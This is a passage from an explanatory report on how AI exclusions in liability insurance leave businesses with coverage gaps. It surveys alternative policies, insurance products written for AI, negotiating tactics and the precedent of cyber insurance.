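In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that Doyle also warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Doyle's colleague Nick Studer explained that AI often just changes how a familiar accident happens, and he thinks it will be impossible to "unbundle it from the causal pathways". Suppose a pallet falls on a visitor to a warehouse because AI software chose the wrong shelf, a worker stacked the pallet badly and a supervisor skipped an inspection. If the policy has no AI exclusion, the insurer pays no matter which of the three was to blame, but an exclusion may lead the warehouse and its insurer to argue for years about the software's role.

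Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, criticizes cyber insurers both for blanket AI exclusions and for policies that don't mention AI, which leave customers guessing whether they are covered. On this view, the best policy explicitly covers AI.

CSIS claims that the exclusions will slow the adoption of AI because businesses often treat an activity they cannot insure as prohibited. Its example is the 2012 sanctions that cut Iranian oil tankers off from liability insurance. Almost all large ports required that insurance, so the tankers could not unload and Iran's exports fell sharply.

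The comparison is weak for most small firms, because nobody checks a café's insurance before it uses a chatbot. It fits a contractor better if the client insists on a policy with no AI exclusion. Many businesses may also keep using AI because they don't know about the gap. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 insurance buyers at organizations that use generative AI, more than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms believed their insurance already covered generative AI risks. In the short run, an exclusion seems more likely to leave a business with an unexpected bill than to stop it using AI.

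CSIS accepts that insurers lack the data to price AI. It wants the government to build a database of AI incidents, license independent auditors and prepare to share the cost of a catastrophe, as it does with terrorism insurance.

Greenberg expects the industry to solve more of the problem itself, through a mixture of clearer wording, exclusions and separate AI policies. Insurers would also learn to charge different businesses different prices, perhaps with the help of certificates for good AI management. In this view, an exclusion is partly a way to move AI claims into a policy with its own premium.

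### Who has a commercial interest

Nearly everyone in this debate has a financial interest in it. Chubb could save money by excluding AI claims from one policy and earn more by selling another. Aon and Marsh make money by arranging insurance for businesses, so they gain when insurers offer more cover. Jones Day and Haynes Boone represent policyholders in disputes with insurers.

Testudo sells AI insurance, so it has a reason to publicize lawsuits. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that traditional insurers were "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". Gallagher Re, which published Testudo's figures, also helped launch Testudo's policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells AI insurance, has reported that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was unpriced.

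These interests do not make the figures wrong. The small starting number behind the 978% is a better reason for caution.

### Which other policies might pay

A business may already have another policy that covers a claim its general liability insurer has excluded. Chubb's guide for risk managers lists cyber, crime, media, technology errors and omissions, and directors and officers policies among those an AI incident may trigger. These policies mostly cover financial harm. Insurers usually exclude bodily injury and property damage from them because they expect general liability policies to cover both.

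| Policy | AI claims it might cover | Bodily injury and property damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Data breaches and hacking, and sometimes copying | Usually not covered |
| Technology errors and omissions | A client's financial loss from a vendor's faulty software | Usually not covered, unless the buyer adds it |
| Employment practices | Biased hiring or dismissal | Usually not covered |
| Media | Libel, privacy and copyright claims over published content | Usually not covered |
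| Separate products liability | Injury or damage caused by a product | Covered, unless the policy has CG 35 08 |

The restaurant whose AI-written newsletter libelled a supplier could claim on a media policy. A cyber policy might also cover a copying claim, depending on its wording. *Gallagher Re* says cyber insurance generally does not cover infringement by AI output, but Covington's *Generative AI Loss Adds New Risk Area to Insurance Policies* (2023) notes that many specialized cyber policies cover the unauthorized use of copyright or trademarks.

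The health food shop whose chatbot recommended a dangerous pill has fewer options, because none of the first four policies in the table is likely to pay for the customer's hospital treatment. Technology errors and omissions insurance has the further drawback of being designed for companies that supply technology, not those that use it, according to Risk & Insurance.

Professional policies for doctors, architects and engineers are an exception. Mistakes in these professions often injure people, so the policies normally cover injury. A contractor with similar cover for design work might recover something for a floor that collapsed because of an AI's bad calculations, as long as that policy has no AI exclusion of its own.

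Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* warns that most technology errors and omissions wording is based on a human making the decisions and may not clearly apply when an AI agent acts alone. CSIS mentions advice to check how cyber and technology policies define "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by a rogue agent.

The AI vendor is unlikely to cover what the insurer excludes. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other model providers offer comparable terms. A shop that paid $1,200 for its chatbot in that period could therefore recover at most $1,200 toward a $300,000 injury claim. Several large vendors promise to protect business customers from intellectual property claims, but CSIS notes that this promise does not cover bodily injury or defamation.

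### The Geneva Association's table

A table in the Geneva Association's October 2025 report lists 14 AI risks, from libel to autonomous weapons, against eight types of insurance. CSIS counts 13 of the 112 cells as "available" and 9 as "limited", and describes the other 90 as excluded. CSIS presents the table as showing insurers' retreat from AI.

The association adapted its entries from a 2023 Aon fact sheet, which the FDF (2023), a British food and drink trade body, has put online. The entries predate ISO's AI exclusions, so they cannot show the effect of those exclusions. Aon described them as "common coverage starting points" that vary from one risk to another. The third category is also less absolute in the fact sheet, which reads "Excluded, unless customised contingent liability added", so a buyer can sometimes pay to add the missing cover.

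Counting cells also exaggerates the gaps, because a business needs only one policy for each risk. An employment policy, for example, isn't meant to pay for a product recall. If exactly one type of policy covered each of the 14 risks, only 14 of the 112 cells would be "available", one more than CSIS found.

The entries for physical harm are more worrying. CSIS reports that cover for bodily injury and property damage is available under product liability and general liability policies, the two that CG 35 08 and CG 40 47 change.

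### Policies written for AI

Several insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, but only some of them replace what CG 40 47 removes.

| Policy | Highest reported limit | Main buyers | Does it pay for bodily injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSB | Not reported | Small businesses | Yes, and for property damage and advertising injury |
| Testudo | $9.25 million | Medium-sized and large users of generative AI | Yes, if the claim arises from AI output |
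| Armilla | $25 million | Organizations that depend on AI models | Not reported |
| AIUC | $50 million | AI companies such as ElevenLabs | Not reported |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Not reported | AI developers, and companies that use AI internally | Mainly pays for financial loss when a model underperforms |

HSB's policy appears to be the closest replacement for a small firm. AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026* (2026), an online guide, says HSB launched the policy in March 2026 with cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. The guide names no authors, so a buyer should confirm the cover in the policy.

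Testudo's limit rose to $9.25 million when the insurers Atrium and QBE agreed to back it. According to Risk & Insurance, the policy is meant to cover lawsuits such as copyright and bodily injury claims. Before the launch, Big “I” reported that Testudo planned to insure companies that use other firms' AI, but not developers or vendors.

Armilla AI (2026) raised its limit to $25 million in January. Its policy covers harm from a model's errors and invented answers, and Armilla assesses the model's quality while the policy runs. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The insurer and customer agree on a target, such as 95% accuracy, and the policy pays if the model does worse. That could help a bank whose fraud detector fails, but it does not replace the injury cover the contractor lost.

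Other insurers have added AI cover to policies they already sell. CFC did so in seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL adds cover for generative AI to a cyber policy, but only for companies that build or run their own models, so the addition doesn't cover a shop that uses ChatGPT. Insurance Journal's *Tech Update* (2026) describes another new AI policy from Corgi that covers malfunctions and biased output.

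CSIS points out that even a $50 million limit is small beside lawsuits that seek billions. That matters to AI developers, but any of the reported limits is more than enough for a plumber who used to have $1 million of general liability cover. For the plumber, the important questions are whether the insurer will sell the policy and what it costs.

None of these accounts includes a premium. Lewin-Smith told Ross that Testudo can produce a quote within an hour. The Geneva Association expects uncertainty to make AI cover expensive, especially for small firms. More than two-thirds of the buyers in its survey said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that covered generative AI, though the association treats that result with caution. For Kirkland's neighbourhood associations, 10% of the $4,153 premium would be about $415, which may not be enough for a separate policy.

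Levine and colleagues warn that AI-specific cover can create gaps, and timing is one likely cause. Testudo's policy, unlike most general liability policies, covers only claims made while it is in force. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives advice that injures a customer in 2027, the shop drops its AI policy in 2028, and the customer sues in 2029. The shop's 2027 general liability policy would have paid if it had no AI exclusion, but the AI policy would not pay unless the shop had bought extra time to report claims.

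A business can also be left with a gap if its AI policy covers only the AI it uses itself. The wholesaler whose supplier wrote faulty shelving instructions with a chatbot would still have no cover, because ISO's exclusion applies to AI whoever used it.

### What buyers can negotiate

The simplest solution is to persuade the insurer to delete the exclusion. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026) recommends trying this first. A large company is more likely to succeed than a café, though the café's broker may find another insurer that does not use the exclusion.

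If the insurer refuses, the next best option for most firms is CG 40 48 instead of CG 40 47, because CG 40 48 keeps their cover for injuries and damage. They could then buy a media policy for libel and copying claims, which is easier than finding new cover for injuries.

Carve-backs are another option. Besides bodily injury, property damage and incidental use, Jones Day suggests exceptions for negligence, security failures and vicarious liability (being held responsible for someone else's conduct). Insurers will probably resist an exception for negligence, since most injury lawsuits allege it and the exclusion would then bar few claims. An exception for incidental use is easier to defend, but it should define "incidental". Otherwise the insurer and policyholder may disagree about whether asking a chatbot for one measurement counts.

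A buyer can also ask for an exclusion that requires a closer link between the AI and the claim. Haynes Boone suggests replacing "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" with "for", so that the exclusion applies only to a claim "for" the negligent use of AI. The shop would then probably keep its cover for the customer who slipped because a chatbot's staff rota left nobody to mop the floor, since that customer would be suing over the wet floor. The exclusion would still apply to the customer hurt by a chatbot's advice about a ladder, because that claim would be about the advice.

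Larger companies have further options, according to Fenwick. They can set up a captive, an insurer that they own and that covers their own risks. They can also buy a "difference-in-conditions" layer, which pays for some claims that the main policy's narrower terms leave out. With a captive, the company's own money still pays the claims unless the captive buys reinsurance.

### What happened with cyber insurance

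Insurers have moved a technology's risks out of general liability policies before. Narrow cyber policies with low limits appeared in the late 1990s. Over the next two decades, ISO added exclusions for electronic data and cyber losses to general liability, while the separate cyber insurance market grew. Large data breaches at Target, Equifax and other companies between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers the claims records they needed to set prices. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, sees the "same playbook applied to AI", CSIS reports. The broker Gallagher also calls the response to silent cyber a "proven playbook" and cites a prediction that stand-alone AI insurance could be a $4.8 billion market by 2032.

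Cyber insurance is a precedent for a separate market, but that market took about 20 years to grow and may have done little to prevent losses. The academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS summarizes, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did not push their customers hard to improve security.

Cyber insurance is a less reassuring precedent for physical injuries. Lost data was never a good fit for general liability, so separate cyber policies filled a gap. But those policies generally leave out bodily injury, and ISO's cyber incident exclusion removes it from general liability when a hack is the cause. If a hacker shuts off a factory's ventilation and a visitor collapses, a company with both policies may get no payment from either. AI could leave the same gap unless more of the new policies cover injuries, as HSB's reportedly does.
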